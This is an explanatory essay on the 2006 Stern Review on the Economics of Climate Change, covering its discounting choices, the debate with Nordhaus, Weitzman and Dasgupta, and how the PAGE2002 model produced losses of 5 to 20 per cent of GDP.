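# The Stern Review's case for early climate action: catastrophe risk, discounting, policy influence and lessons for AI risk

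## What the Stern Review was and what it claimed

The British government published the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change on 30 October 2006. Nicholas Stern, then head of the Government Economic Service, led the team that wrote it. The Review concluded that strong cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, begun at once, would cost far less than the damage they would prevent. Most economists who had worked on the subject had recommended much slower cuts, and the Review set off a dispute in the profession about how to value the distant future and how to account for the risk of catastrophe.

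### Who wrote it, and how

Gordon Brown, then Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), announced on 19 July 2005 that he had asked Stern to lead the work. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury were to run it jointly and report to the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, and to Brown by autumn 2006, according to IEMA's *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2005), a notice from a British professional body for environmental managers. Brown wanted to know how the world could move to a low-carbon economy, on what timescale and with which policies; how far countries could adapt to a changed climate; and what the findings would mean for Britain's existing goals. The team took written submissions from October 2005 to January 2006 and visited several countries, according to *What is the Stern Review* from the London School of Economics, where Stern is now a professor.

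Stern was an academic specialist in public finance until 1993 and later chief economist of the World Bank. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had been building climate-economy models for years, wrote in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that Stern's background in public finance showed in every chapter. He thought the Review was impressive and worth a few days' study. He also called it a political document, and complained that the government had published it without asking independent experts to appraise its methods.

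Richard Tol and Gary Yohe, two economists who criticised the Stern Review within weeks of its release, counted a team of 23 and some 575 pages. Martin Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, put the length at close to 700 pages, and the book edition of January 2007 probably accounts for the difference. The first 13 of the Review's 27 chapters cover the science, the ethics of long-term decisions, the effects of warming on rich and poor countries, and the cost of stabilising the climate. The rest deal with policy: carbon prices, new technology, adaptation and international agreements. Only the sixth chapter adds up the total damage in a formal model, and much of the academic debate concerns that chapter. Stern's team answered some of the first critics in a postscript with a technical annex.

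### The headline claims

According to the launch press notice, which Resilience republished as *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), average temperatures risked rising by more than 5°C above their pre-industrial level under business as usual, meaning that governments adopted no new policy to cut emissions. Stern's team estimated the harm as equivalent to losing at least 5 per cent of GDP each year, "now and forever". That estimate covered a narrow range of effects and relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2001 scientific assessment. The loss could reach 20 per cent of GDP or more when the team added newer evidence (for instance, that thawing permafrost may release more greenhouse gas), effects on human life and the environment, and extra weight for losses that fall on poor people.

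The phrase "now and forever" is easy to misread. Stern's team had converted a long and uncertain stream of losses, most of them far in the future, into a constant percentage cut in consumption. Nordhaus pointed out that the loss in 2006 appeared to be zero.

By comparison, the team estimated that it would cost about 1 per cent of global GDP a year to hold greenhouse gases between 450 and 550 ppm CO2e (parts per million of all greenhouse gases in the air, expressed as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide). The level was 280 ppm before industrialisation and 430 ppm in 2006, only 20 ppm below the lower end of that range. The team argued that exceeding 550 ppm would greatly increase the risk of serious harm while saving little money, and that staying below 450 ppm would be very expensive in the near term and might not be feasible. Weitzman calculated that meeting the 550 ppm goal would require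 emissions to fall by about 3 per cent a year, starting more or less immediately.

Stern called the conclusion "essentially optimistic", because there was still time to act, but warned that a delay of even a decade or two would be dangerous. The press notice also cautioned that models that run over centuries do not give precise forecasts, and that the team meant its modelling to illustrate the scale of the effects.

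### The tools behind the numbers

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up a policy's costs and benefits in money and adopting the policy if the benefits are larger. This is awkward for climate policy because the costs come early, when firms replace power stations and households pay more for energy, while the benefits are avoided damage, much of it a century or more away. To compare the two, economists convert each future sum into a present value, the amount that would count for as much today. The conversion depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a gain or loss counts for less with each year it lies in the future.

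Small differences in the discount rate have large effects over long periods. At 1 per cent a year, £1 million of damage a hundred years from now has a present value of about £370,000. At 5 per cent, the figure is about £7,600. Two economists who agree completely about the damage can therefore differ almost fiftyfold on how much it is worth spending to prevent it.

Dominic Webb (2008), in *The Stern Review and the discount rate*, used Stern's own notes to explain to Members of Parliament two reasons for discounting. People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. One might also care less about the future simply because it is the future, which is a moral judgement as much as an economic one. Economists combine these reasons in the Ramsey formula. For ordinary public projects, the British Treasury uses a headline rate of 3.5 per cent, which HM Treasury's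 *Environmental discount rate review conclusion* describes as the rate at which society values the present compared to the future.

Nobody knows how bad climate change will be, so the analysis also needs a way to handle risk, and economists usually use expected utility. They assume that an extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, and use that assumption to convert each possible level of consumption into a level of welfare. They then average welfare over all the outcomes, weighting each by its probability. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that a society keeps all its consumption and a one in ten chance that it loses half. The average loss is 5 per cent. Stern's team assumed that when a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more pound to that person halves. On that assumption, the society should be willing to give up 6.7 per cent of its consumption for certain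 to avoid the risk. If the bad outcome is instead a loss of nine-tenths, the average loss is 9 per cent, but the society should be willing to give up about 21 per cent, more than twice the average loss.

The damage estimates come from an integrated assessment model, a computer model that combines the economy and the climate. It uses assumptions about population and growth to project emissions, then calculates the resulting concentration of greenhouse gases in the air and the temperature. Another equation converts the temperature into lost output, and discounting reduces the losses over time to one figure. Stern's team used a model called PAGE2002 because it let them treat uncertainty statistically, by running it many times with randomly drawn parameters. Nordhaus's model, DICE, is instead designed to find the emissions path that gives the highest discounted welfare.

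Such models are used to estimate the social cost of carbon, the present value of all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do. A company that burns coal pays for the coal but not for this damage, which is why Stern called climate change the greatest market failure the world had seen. The Review estimated the damage at $85 or more per tonne of carbon dioxide under business as usual. Trading schemes had already revealed many ways to cut emissions for less than $25 a tonne. If both estimates are right, each tonne cut this way leaves the world at least $60 better off, and the obvious remedy is to make emitters pay a price for carbon. Nordhaus agreed entirely on the need for a carbon price. He thought it was almost absent from political debate, and he credited the Review with putting it forward.

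### What economists had recommended before 2006

Most earlier models had pointed to what Nordhaus called the climate-policy ramp, with modest emissions cuts in the near term and sharp cuts later. The reasoning is that capital earns a return. Investment in machines, education and research, including research on low-carbon energy, makes a society richer, so it can afford to cut emissions faster later. Cutting hard now means giving up investments that would have yielded more. Weitzman made the same argument from the consumer's side, saying that a higher interest rate strengthens the wish to take pleasure now and put off pain.

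Nordhaus wrote that the models still produced the ramp after more than a decade of revisions and changes in their climate goals and treatment of the science. When David Kelly and Charles Kolstad surveyed the field in 1999, they were surprised to find a consensus that "modest controls are generally optimal", at least when interest rates matched real ones and future growth was low.

The ramp allowed considerably more warming than Stern did. By Weitzman's account, the gradual paths that most economists favoured would take concentrations past 600 ppm within a century. By then temperatures would have risen about 2.5°C, and they would keep rising to well above 3°C. Stabilising at 550 ppm would limit the rise to about 2°C after a century and, with luck, to about 3°C permanently. Robert Mendelsohn, a Yale economist, wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that economists had long argued stabilising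 at 550 ppm was inefficient because the costs far outweighed the benefits.

The one prominent exception was William Cline. In his 1992 book *The Economics of Global Warming*, he assessed an aggressive worldwide programme of emissions cuts over two to three centuries and supported it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Study Says Global Warming Will Hinder US Economy, Suggests `Carbon Tax'* reported his damage estimates as 6 to 20 per cent of American GDP, far above earlier projections. This range resembles Stern's 5 to 20 per cent only by coincidence. Cline's percentages described annual losses in a very hot and distant future, whereas Stern's team averaged losses over all years from the present on.

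Cline later summarised the calculation in *Modelling economically efficient abatement of greenhouse gases*. The usual benchmark was a doubling of carbon dioxide, which he thought would cost the United States only 1 to 2 per cent of GDP. But he expected carbon dioxide to keep rising after that because there was plenty of coal left to burn, and his central projection for 2300 was 10°C of warming. He then costed a programme that would cut world emissions by a third, to 4 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and hold them there. The cost peaked at about 3.5 per cent of world output and settled near 2.5 per cent.

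In Cline's central case, the benefits averaged somewhat less than the costs. The programme returned $1.30 of benefit for each dollar spent when he gave the high-damage case three times the weight of the low-damage one and discounted at about 2 per cent a year, with no discount for the passage of time alone. He excluded catastrophes, such as a shutdown of the ocean circulation that warms northern Europe, but noted that they might justify going further.

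Nordhaus, working at the same time with DICE, had reached nearly the opposite answer. His best path cut emissions by 10 per cent below business as usual, rising to 15 per cent in the following century, while emissions under business as usual more than tripled by 2100. He found that even freezing emissions at their current level would do more economic harm than good. Cline took DICE, changed its parameters one after another, and traced most of the disagreement to the discount rate. So specialists had already had the main argument over the Review more than a decade before Stern began. The ramp had remained the majority view, but now the head of Britain's government economists had sided with Cline.

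The critics agreed with Stern that some action was justified but disagreed about how deep the first cuts should go. Tol and Yohe accepted that there was an economic case for immediate climate policy and that delay would raise its cost, but said this was already known. Nordhaus thought Stern's results were correct "in sign if not in size".

### The argument in steps

Stern's team made their case through many lines of argument rather than a proof. In its simplest form, the case is as follows.

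1. Under business as usual, greenhouse gases will go on accumulating and will probably do large, though uncertain, damage to people's lives and incomes.
2. Some of the possible outcomes are catastrophic, and a sound policy gives them weight according to how likely and how bad they are, instead of planning only for the most probable case.
3. The welfare of future generations matters nearly as much as the welfare of people alive today.
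4. Holding concentrations between 450 and 550 ppm CO2e would cost only about 1 per cent of GDP a year.
5. Delay makes the same target more expensive and eventually puts it out of reach, because the gases stay in the air and the stock keeps growing.
6. Therefore governments should act strongly and early.

The Review's calculations depend heavily on its moral claim about future generations, which lets losses in the year 2200 count against spending in 2006. Nordhaus and Weitzman both directed their main criticism at that claim. The claim about delay supports the case for acting early, because a defender of the ramp can grant that the damage will be large and the cuts affordable, and still prefer to leave most of the effort to richer descendants. The argument from catastrophe risk may hold without the rest of the formal analysis. Weitzman rejected the Review's discounting but thought that the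 need to insure against catastrophe might justify some of Stern's conclusions anyway.

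## How much weight the Review gave to future generations

The Stern Review discounted future consumption at about 1.4 per cent a year. Nearly all of that rate reflects an expectation that future people will be richer, and only 0.1 of a percentage point reflects the fact that they will live later. Economists have argued about that 0.1 more than about any other number in the Review.

### The formula and the Review's values

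In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked how much a nation should save for its descendants. The formula that now carries his name is

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per head. Pure time preference, δ, is the part of r that gives future welfare less weight only because it comes later. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, that value falls by about η per cent.

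Suppose consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. If η is 1, a pound next year is worth 2 per cent less than a pound now, because it goes to someone 2 per cent richer. If η is 2, it is worth 4 per cent less. Any δ is added to this discount and would apply even if nobody got richer.

Weitzman gives the Review's base case as δ = 0.1 per cent, η = 1 and g = 1.3 per cent, so r = 1.4 per cent. The growth figure is an average. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2007), a reply to critics, Dietz, Anderson, Stern and colleagues put growth per head at 0.9 per cent a year at first, rising to 1.4 per cent by the late 22nd century.

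If consumption per person grows by 1.3 per cent a year, people a century from now will consume about 3.6 times as much as people today. With η = 1, an extra pound for one of them is therefore worth about 27p now, and δ reduces this to 25p. Stern's team therefore discounted the future substantially. When Nordhaus complains of a "near-zero social discount rate", he means δ alone. In *Climate Economics*, a survey of the papers that the Review provoked, Heal (2008) found that people often confused δ with the overall discount rate.

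δ matters so much because the Review set η = 1, which means that losing 1 per cent of consumption does the same harm to a rich person as to a poor one. The rich person loses more pounds, but each matters proportionately less. Most climate models express damage as a share of output, so the damage in pounds grows with the economy, and this cancels the discount for wealth. As Weitzman pointed out, r then exceeds g by exactly δ, whatever growth turns out to be. Losing 5 per cent of GDP in a hundred years therefore counts almost as heavily as losing 5 per cent today, and only δ makes it count for less.

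Both sides also acknowledge that the formula is valid only for small changes along a given growth path, and that severe warming could alter the path. Heal noted that the discount rate could even turn negative if consumption fell. For this reason, Dietz and colleagues called it a basic mistake to begin the ethical analysis by looking for an appropriate discount rate. They started from δ and η and used them to calculate welfare on each simulated path. The 1.4 per cent is best read as a summary of what those choices imply when growth is roughly as expected.

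### The argument for a δ close to zero

The Stern Review starts from the premise that we should judge a climate policy by its total effect on the welfare of everyone it affects. It also holds that a person's welfare counts equally whenever they are born. This second premise has a long history in economics, and the Review could appeal to Ramsey and Arthur Pigou and, among later economists, to Robert Solow and Amartya Sen. Heal quotes Ramsey's remark that discounting future utilities is "ethically indefensible and arises purely from a weakness of the imagination". He agrees, and compares a positive δ to valuing people in Asia differently from people in Africa, but adds that this is an ethical judgement that nobody can prove as a theorem.

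The third premise allows one exception. It would be odd to give full weight to future benefits when nobody may be alive to enjoy them. If there is a fixed chance each year that humanity dies out, the probability that anyone is alive to benefit shrinks by that percentage every year, and multiplying future welfare by this probability has the same effect as discounting it. This probability should reflect only causes of extinction outside the analysis, such as a meteor, because the risk that warming itself might end civilisation should be counted in the damages from climate change.

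A table in the Review's technical annex converts values of δ into humanity's chance of surviving a century. The Review's δ of 0.1 per cent implies a chance of about 90 per cent, while a δ of 1.5 per cent implies only 22 per cent. Anyone who defended 1.5 per cent on the basis of extinction risk would have to think humanity will probably be gone in a hundred years. Even the Review's figure is fairly pessimistic, since it implies a nearly 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. Nordhaus thought extinction estimates only vaguely justified that figure. Heal considered the risk of extinction over two centuries small enough to ignore and preferred a δ of zero.

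People are impatient about their own lives, and any one government project may fail, but Dietz and colleagues argued only that neither fact should affect δ when the analysis covers the whole world over many generations. Later UK government guidance described the objection to pure time preference as concerning large and practically irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present.

To show the effect of a higher δ, Dietz and colleagues compared two people with the same income, one born in 1972 and the other in 2007. With δ at 2 per cent, the older person has twice the ethical weight of the younger. They doubted that many people would accept this as a basis for public policy. *Discounting and Welfare Analysis Over Time*, a working paper from the CESifo research network, also supports the team's approach. It argues that η is a better instrument than δ for spreading welfare evenly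 among generations. This seems right, because η favours whichever generation is poorer, while δ gives the later one less weight even if warming has made it worse off.

### Other ethical positions

Nordhaus replied that the team had picked one ethical theory out of several. Each generation might only have to leave behind as much total capital as it inherited, counting machines, skills, technology and nature together, and many values of δ would satisfy that rule. Or society might follow the philosopher John Rawls and do the best it can for the poorest generation. That is the present one, since productivity will probably keep rising, so people today should consume much more. A very cautious society might instead make the worst possible future as bearable as it could, by stockpiling vaccines, grain, oil and water.

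The list shows that adding up everyone's welfare is not the only respectable starting point. It gives much less support to a δ of 2 per cent, because none of these rules includes a reason to count people for less the later they are born. Some of the alternatives also call for stronger action than the Review did. *Economics, ethics and climate change* (Dietz, Hepburn and Stern, 2008) mentions philosophers who think that future people have a right to a climate that does not threaten their physical security. It also points out that a duty to pass on capital is hard to meet with machines and schools if a stable climate has been lost, because nothing can fully replace it.

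Nordhaus made a more damaging point, taken from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, that one should not settle on δ before finding out what it implies. He imagined scientists discovering a "wrinkle" in the climate that would reduce output by 0.01 per cent every year from 2200 onwards. By his calculation, the Review's values of δ and η would justify spending 15 per cent of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it, which he called absurd. The example relies on losses that continue for ever, but so does part of the Review's own estimate. Dietz and colleagues admitted that δ = 0.1 per cent and η = 1 together place a very high weight on the future.

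Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, argued directly on moral grounds for a positive δ. They drew on a tradition going back to David Hume, in which people owe more to those close to them than to strangers. They thought this "agent-relative" ethics probably matched public attitudes around the world, and said Stern's team had not considered it.

Dietz and colleagues accepted that such loyalties had helped societies to cooperate, but thought them a poor guide when those who cause the harm and those who suffer it live generations apart. The 2008 paper, which Hepburn co-wrote, adds that someone may favour family and friends in private life and still want public policy to be impartial. A constant δ is also hard to justify this way, because it gives every generation less weight than the one before. Affection may well fade between one's children and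 one's great-grandchildren, but it is hard to see why a stranger born in 2300 should be owed less than one born in 2200.

### Whether markets can supply the rate

Nordhaus and Weitzman preferred to infer the discount rate from people's behavior. Weitzman called the Review's position paternalistic. He argued that economists are supposed to distinguish their own preferences from other people's, and should at least try to learn how society weighs the future from what it saves and invests.

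Behaviour gives less information about δ than this suggests. Nordhaus explained that we can observe two terms in the Ramsey formula, the return on capital and the growth of consumption (g), but not δ or η. If capital earns 6 per cent and consumption grows at 2 per cent, many pairs of δ and η fit. Weitzman's guess at what most economists would accept was a "trio of twos", with δ and g both at 2 per cent and η at 2. But he also thought δ = 1 per cent with η = 2.5 reasonable, and even δ = 0 with η = 3. All three pairs give a discount rate of 6 per cent. At that rate, a loss a century away has a hundredth of the present value it has at Stern's rate. An economist can therefore treat all generations equally (δ = 0) and still discount at market rates. The market evidence counts against the Review's combination of a very low δ with a low η.

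Stern's team denied that markets could determine how much weight future generations should get. Dietz and colleagues noted that British government bonds with fifty years to run had recently paid about half a per cent after inflation, while some investments returned 15 or 20 per cent. There is no substantial market in benefits a century away. The 2008 paper adds that market rates reflect the preferences of the rich more heavily and leave out people not yet born. They also reflect each person's own chance of dying, which is far higher than humanity's chance of extinction.

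According to Heal, the discount rate equals the return on capital only if there are no taxes, no market failures, and perfect foresight for all future time. Climate change is itself a market failure, so the equality does not hold in this case.

Weitzman himself supplied some of the best evidence for the team's side. Short-term American government debt has paid about 1 per cent a year after inflation, and shares about 7 per cent. He solved for the δ and η that would explain both figures and got a δ of 151 per cent a year and an η of 150, values that nobody holds. The theory that connects preferences to market returns must therefore be missing something important, perhaps people's fear of rare disasters, so the numbers economists use it to infer from market data have little authority.

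Showing that markets are poor evidence of people's ethical values does not answer his complaint about whose values should count. The 2008 paper suggests asking members of the public for their ethical views, after philosophers have helped to inform them. The argument for the climate-policy ramp also does not depend on a theory about preferences. If other investments earn 6 per cent, they may help descendants more than emissions cuts would, provided that each generation passes on the proceeds and that money can compensate for the damage from climate change.

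### Dasgupta's objection to η

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, criticised the Review's choice of the other parameter, η. In remarks quoted in the blog post *Dasgupta on the Stern Review* (2006), he described the call for strong, immediate action as "an implication of their views on intergenerational equity" more than a response to new facts about the climate. He thought that setting η to 1 showed too little concern for inequality. The people who would pay for emissions cuts are poorer than most of the people who would benefit. With the growth figures above, and before δ is applied, a pound for someone living a century from now is worth 27p if η is 1 and less than 8p if η is 2. Dasgupta favoured values between 2 and 4.

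He supported this with an example about saving. Take an economy with no uncertainty, in which investment earns 4 per cent a year, and give it the Review's δ and η. How much of its income should the present generation save? In the simplest model all income comes from wealth, so a society that saves a share s of its income grows at s times r. Putting that into the Ramsey formula gives

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

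With r = 4 per cent, δ = 0.1 per cent and η = 1, the model's optimal saving rate is 97.5 per cent. Doubling η halves the rate to 49 per cent, and η = 4 lowers it to 24 per cent. The blog discussion *Right-wing hacks in action, part CXXXIV (Arnold Kling edition)* (2006) reproduces Dasgupta's comment that Britain was saving about 15 per cent of GDP, and that saving 97.5 per cent would in effect require the current generation to starve itself.

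Weitzman used the same formula and also got a saving rate of almost 100 per cent. In *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, Smith distinguishes Dasgupta's normative objection, that nobody ought to save so much, from Weitzman's descriptive objection, that nobody does.

Dietz and colleagues answered that Dasgupta's result depends on how his model represents production. In his example, saving is the only source of growth. Real economies also grow because technology improves, which makes later generations richer without sacrifice by earlier ones. They said that if technical progress accounts for much of growth, the Review's values are consistent with observed saving rates.

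A rough calculation supports part of this reply. If technical progress drives all long-run growth and capital earns three-tenths of national income, the Review's values imply net saving of about 28 per cent of income, which is high for Britain but not absurd. However, that rate applies only once capital has accumulated enough for its return to fall to 1.4 per cent. While investment still earns 4 per cent, the Review's values imply saving more. The reply therefore removes the most startling number but leaves a real mismatch with behaviour. On the other hand, the simple formula is a harsh test of anyone's values. With Weitzman's trio of twos and a 6 per cent return, it gives a saving rate of a third of income.

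Dietz and colleagues also answered the inequality argument by showing what a high η implies. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 25 times as much to one person as to another with five times the income. Taking a dollar from the richer person to give to the poorer one would then be acceptable even if 96 cents were lost on the way. They found this hard to believe, and said that anyone who used η = 2 between generations also had to accept it between people alive today. At η = 1 the tolerable loss is still 80 cents. They thought that values from 1 to 1.5 would interest most people, but conceded that there was a plausible ethical case for higher ones.

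The standard model uses a single parameter, η, to measure aversion to risk, to inequality between people alive at the same time, and to inequality between generations. This makes it hard for anyone to choose a value that fits their views on all three. The 2008 paper explains that a higher η gives more weight to the worst climate outcomes and to damage in poor countries, both of which raise the estimated cost of warming. But it also gives less weight to the future as long as the future is richer, which lowers the estimated cost. Someone who worries about the poor today may want a high η for them and a low one for their wealthy descendants, which the model doesn't allow.

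The evidence on η's three roles also conflicts. Some studies of insurance imply an η between 2 and 4, while some interpretations of gambling imply a low or even negative one. Many cost-benefit analyses of public projects ignore differences in income, which amounts to setting η = 0. Dietz and colleagues suggested letting η vary with income, or using models with separate parameters for risk and for inequality over time. They admitted that the main argument for a constant η was convenience. This helps Dasgupta's critics only a little, because the objection that a single value is too crude a summary of people's views applies to η = 1 as well as to η = 2.

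### What specialists recommend

In 2018 Moritz Drupp and three other economists published a survey of nearly 200 experts who had written about discounting. The median long-run discount rate was 2 per cent, and most of them were willing to accept that figure. The median δ was 0.5 per cent, and the most common answer was zero. The median η was 1, the same as in the Review.

These answers are much closer to Stern's values than to Weitzman's trio of twos. At 2 per cent, a loss a century away counts for a little over half as much as at 1.4 per cent, whereas at 6 per cent it counts for almost nothing. The survey weakens the charge that a δ near zero and an η of 1 are eccentric choices, though it does not prove that the Review had the ethics right, and the answers varied widely around the medians.

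The same four researchers later asked philosophers who work on discounting about horizons of at least a hundred years. The two professions made recommendations that pointed to similar climate policies, but for different reasons.

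## How the Review arrived at losses of 5 to 20 per cent

The values of δ and η determine only how much weight a future loss gets. Stern's team estimated the size of the losses in chapter 6 of the Review by adding up two centuries of damage from warming under business as usual. They used PAGE2002, a model built by Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge, and then extended its results with their own assumptions.

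### How PAGE2002 works

PAGE2002 is a fairly simple model that covers 200 years in ten steps and divides the world into eight regions. It tracks carbon dioxide, methane and sulphur hexafluoride, with an allowance for other greenhouse gases. The user supplies a path of emissions. Stern's team chose A2, a scenario from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in which emissions keep growing. Hope had extended the scenario beyond 2100, and in his version the world has 21.5 billion people by 2200.

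The model estimates market and non-market damage from gradual warming in each region. Market damage is lost output in sectors such as farming and energy, and it shows up in GDP. Non-market damage is harm to health and the natural world, which has no market price, so economists have to estimate its value. The model also includes the risk of an abrupt change, such as the loss of the Greenland or West Antarctic ice sheet.

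Scientists and economists disagree about many of these links, so Hope gave 31 of the inputs a range of possible values taken from published studies. Each run of the model picked values at random from these ranges, so one run might combine a sensitive climate with mild damage, and another a less sensitive climate with severe damage. Stern's team ran the model about 1,000 times, each producing a possible path for the next two centuries, whereas many earlier economists had used a single best guess.

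The model gives much lower damages with its default settings than with the Review's. Using his own defaults, Hope (2006), in *The Marginal Impact of CO2 from PAGE2002*, put the average damage from a tonne of carbon at $19, with a range from $4 to $51. The Review's $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide equals $312 per tonne of carbon, about 16 times as much. Ackerman, Stanton and colleagues (2009), in *Did the Stern Review underestimate US and global climate damages?*, attribute the gap to the Review's low δ, since earlier users of the model had drawn δ from a range of 1 to 3 per cent.

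### The damage function

For gradual warming, a short formula gives the share of consumption lost:

d = β(T/2.5)^γ

T is the warming in degrees above the pre-industrial level, β is the loss at 2.5°C, and the exponent γ determines how fast the loss grows with temperature. Most modellers had studied warming of 2 to 3°C and thought it would do little damage overall. They disagreed much more about γ, which has little effect on the loss near 2.5°C but a very large effect at higher temperatures.

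Suppose that 2.5°C of warming costs 1 per cent of consumption. At 5°C, the loss is 2 per cent if the exponent γ is 1, about 2.5 per cent if it is 1.3, and 8 per cent if it is 3. At 7.5°C, the same three values give losses of 3, 4 and 27 per cent.

The Stern Review let γ vary between 1 and 3, with 1.3 as the most likely value. Because the range extends much further above 1.3 than below it, the average value of γ is about 1.8. A minority of runs combine a high γ with a lot of warming, and their huge losses pull the average loss well above the loss in a typical run.

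In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, a reply to critics, Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007) explain that this range covers the values other modellers had used. The range therefore reflects economists' assumptions, with little basis in measurement. Ackerman and colleagues found essentially no evidence that bears directly on γ, since no modern economy has gone through 5°C of warming.

The damage figures are also net of adaptation, the adjustments people make to live with a changed climate. In PAGE2002, adaptation removes at least nine-tenths of market damage in rich countries and half of it in poor ones. It removes a quarter of non-market damage everywhere. Adaptation in the model costs only a small fraction of the damage it prevents.

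### The catastrophe module

Hope modelled abrupt changes, such as the breakup of an ice sheet, separately because they would not follow a smooth curve. In his model, a catastrophe is impossible until warming passes a threshold. The most likely threshold in the Review's runs was 5°C, though a run could draw any value from 2 to 8°C. Each degree above the threshold adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, though a run could draw any value from 1 to 20 points. *Debating Climate Economics* (Ackerman, 2007), a report for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, gives the loss from a catastrophe as between 5 and 20 per cent of output.

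In a run where the chance of a catastrophe rises by 10 percentage points for each degree of warming above 5°C, warming of 7°C brings a 20 per cent chance. If the catastrophe would cost 10 per cent of output, it adds 2 per cent of output to the expected loss.

Few runs get that far by 2100, because warming under the A2 scenario averages only 3.4°C by then. Ackerman and colleagues found that losses from catastrophes came to just 0.3 per cent of world GDP in that year. They thought Stern's team had treated the risk more timidly in the model than in the Review's text, which warned of disruption on the scale of the world wars and the Great Depression.

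The loss is also modest for a catastrophe. If consumption per head grows by 1.3 per cent a year, people in 2200 will be about 13 times as rich as people in 2000. Losing a fifth of their consumption would still leave them more than ten times as rich. Stern's team had argued that the risk of warming ending civilisation should be counted in the damages and not in δ. But the catastrophe module doesn't include that outcome, so the headline figures give almost no guide to how much it would be worth paying to avoid it.

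### From 5 to 20 per cent

The team ran the model with two versions of the climate, each with a shorter and a longer list of damages. *The Economics of Climate Change* (Stern, 2006), the slides for a talk nine days after the Review's publication, gave the four results as percentage losses of consumption. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Damage included | Baseline climate | Stronger feedbacks |
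|---|---|---|
| Market damage and catastrophe risk | 5.0 (0.6 to 12.3) | 6.9 (0.9 to 16.5) |
| The same, plus health and environment | 10.9 (2.2 to 27.4) | 14.4 (2.7 to 32.6) |

The headline figure of 5 per cent is the average loss from market damage and catastrophe risk in the baseline climate scenario. Adding harm to health and the environment raises it to 11 per cent. This is the largest increase in the sequence, and it depends on assigning monetary values to harms that have no market price.

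The rise from 11 to 14 per cent comes from climate feedbacks. As the world warms, soils and forests absorb less carbon, and natural sources such as wetlands release more methane. According to Dietz and colleagues, the feedbacks in the Review add only 0.4°C to average warming in 2100, slightly less than the IPCC projected the following year. The Review also left out some feedbacks that scientists were still studying, such as a large release of methane from the ocean floor.

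Stern's team made the last step, from 14 to about 20 per cent, through an adjustment outside the model. They had added up damage in money across the whole world, so a pound lost in Ethiopia counted the same as a pound lost in Switzerland. That is inconsistent with setting η = 1, which implies that a pound is worth more to a poorer person. Consistency required valuing each region's losses separately and giving more weight to the poorer regions, but the team had not had the opportunity to model regional damage this way. Dietz and colleagues later gave a back-of-the-envelope figure of 6 percentage points for the adjustment's effect.

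A rough check suggests that the adjustment is about the right size. Ackerman and colleagues reran the Review's version of the model and found average losses in 2100 of 0.4 per cent of GDP in the United States, 1.0 per cent in other rich countries and 3.0 per cent in the rest of the world. The world average is 2.2 per cent when weighted by output, much of which comes from rich countries. With η = 1, a 1 per cent loss does the same harm to a rich person as to a poor one, so the average should be weighted by population instead. If nine people in ten live outside the rich countries, that average is about 2.8 per cent, or a quarter higher. Raising 14.4 per cent by a quarter gives 18 per cent, which is close to 20, though the pattern of losses after 2100 could make the true adjustment larger or smaller.

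Both 5 and 20 per cent are averages across model runs, not the limits of a margin of error, and losses in single runs varied much more widely. With the full list of damages and the stronger feedbacks, losses were below 2.7 per cent in one run in twenty and above 32.6 per cent in one run in twenty.

### How future losses became a loss "now and forever"

A loss that starts near zero and grows for two centuries is hard to compare with the yearly cost of cutting emissions. The team therefore used the balanced growth equivalent, a measure that Stern had developed with the economist James Mirrlees in 1972. To calculate it, one works out the expected welfare from a path of consumption, however uneven or uncertain, and then finds the path that provides the same welfare while growing at a constant rate for ever. The balanced growth equivalent is the level of consumption at which this second path starts.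 The team calculated it for a world without climate change and again for the simulated worlds with climate change. The percentage gap between the two is the loss "now and forever".

In the case with stronger feedbacks and the full list of damages, the average loss was 2.9 per cent of GDP in 2100 and 13.8 per cent in 2200. Yet the balanced growth equivalent fell by 14.4 per cent, more than the average loss in any year the team modelled.

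A simplified example shows how this can happen. Assume that population is constant, that η = 1, and that everyone knows in advance what the losses will be. Economic growth then drops out of the calculation, as it did in the comparison of r and g above, and only δ determines how much each year counts. The share of the total weight that falls more than t years ahead is

e^(−δt)

The share that falls more than 200 years ahead is e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent, when δ is 0.1 per cent, and e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, when δ is 1.5 per cent.

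Now suppose the loss rises steadily from zero in 2000 to 2.9 per cent in 2100 and 13.8 per cent in 2200, and then stays there. The Review's δ gives the following weights.

| Period | Share of total weight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2100 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 9% | 8.4% |
| After 2200 | 82% | 13.8% |

The weighted average is about 12 per cent. With δ at 1.5 per cent, the same losses average just under 3 per cent.

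The Review's figure is 14.4 per cent rather than 12 partly because population grows in the A2 scenario, so later centuries contain more people and count for more. But this can only raise the average towards 13.8 per cent, not above it. The rest must come mainly from the treatment of risk. Losses in some runs were far above 13.8 per cent and in others far below, and with η = 1 the very bad outcomes reduce expected welfare by more than the mild ones raise it.

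The years after 2200 therefore dominate the result, although the model stops in 2200. The team assumed that losses would stay at their 2200 level for ever. Dietz and colleagues explain that this implies emissions fall at once to the rate the Earth can absorb naturally, which they put at about 5 billion tonnes a year. The world was emitting more than 40 billion tonnes a year when they wrote. Losses would be larger if emissions kept growing after 2200, and Dietz and colleagues list this among the changes that would raise their estimate most.

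The assumption could also be too pessimistic. If the losses in the simplified example ended in 2200, the weighted average would be less than 1 per cent. That is an extreme case, since a melted ice sheet would take a very long time to grow back. But people in 2300 may well have found ways to live with a hotter climate or to cool it, so the estimate relies heavily on a guess about their technology.

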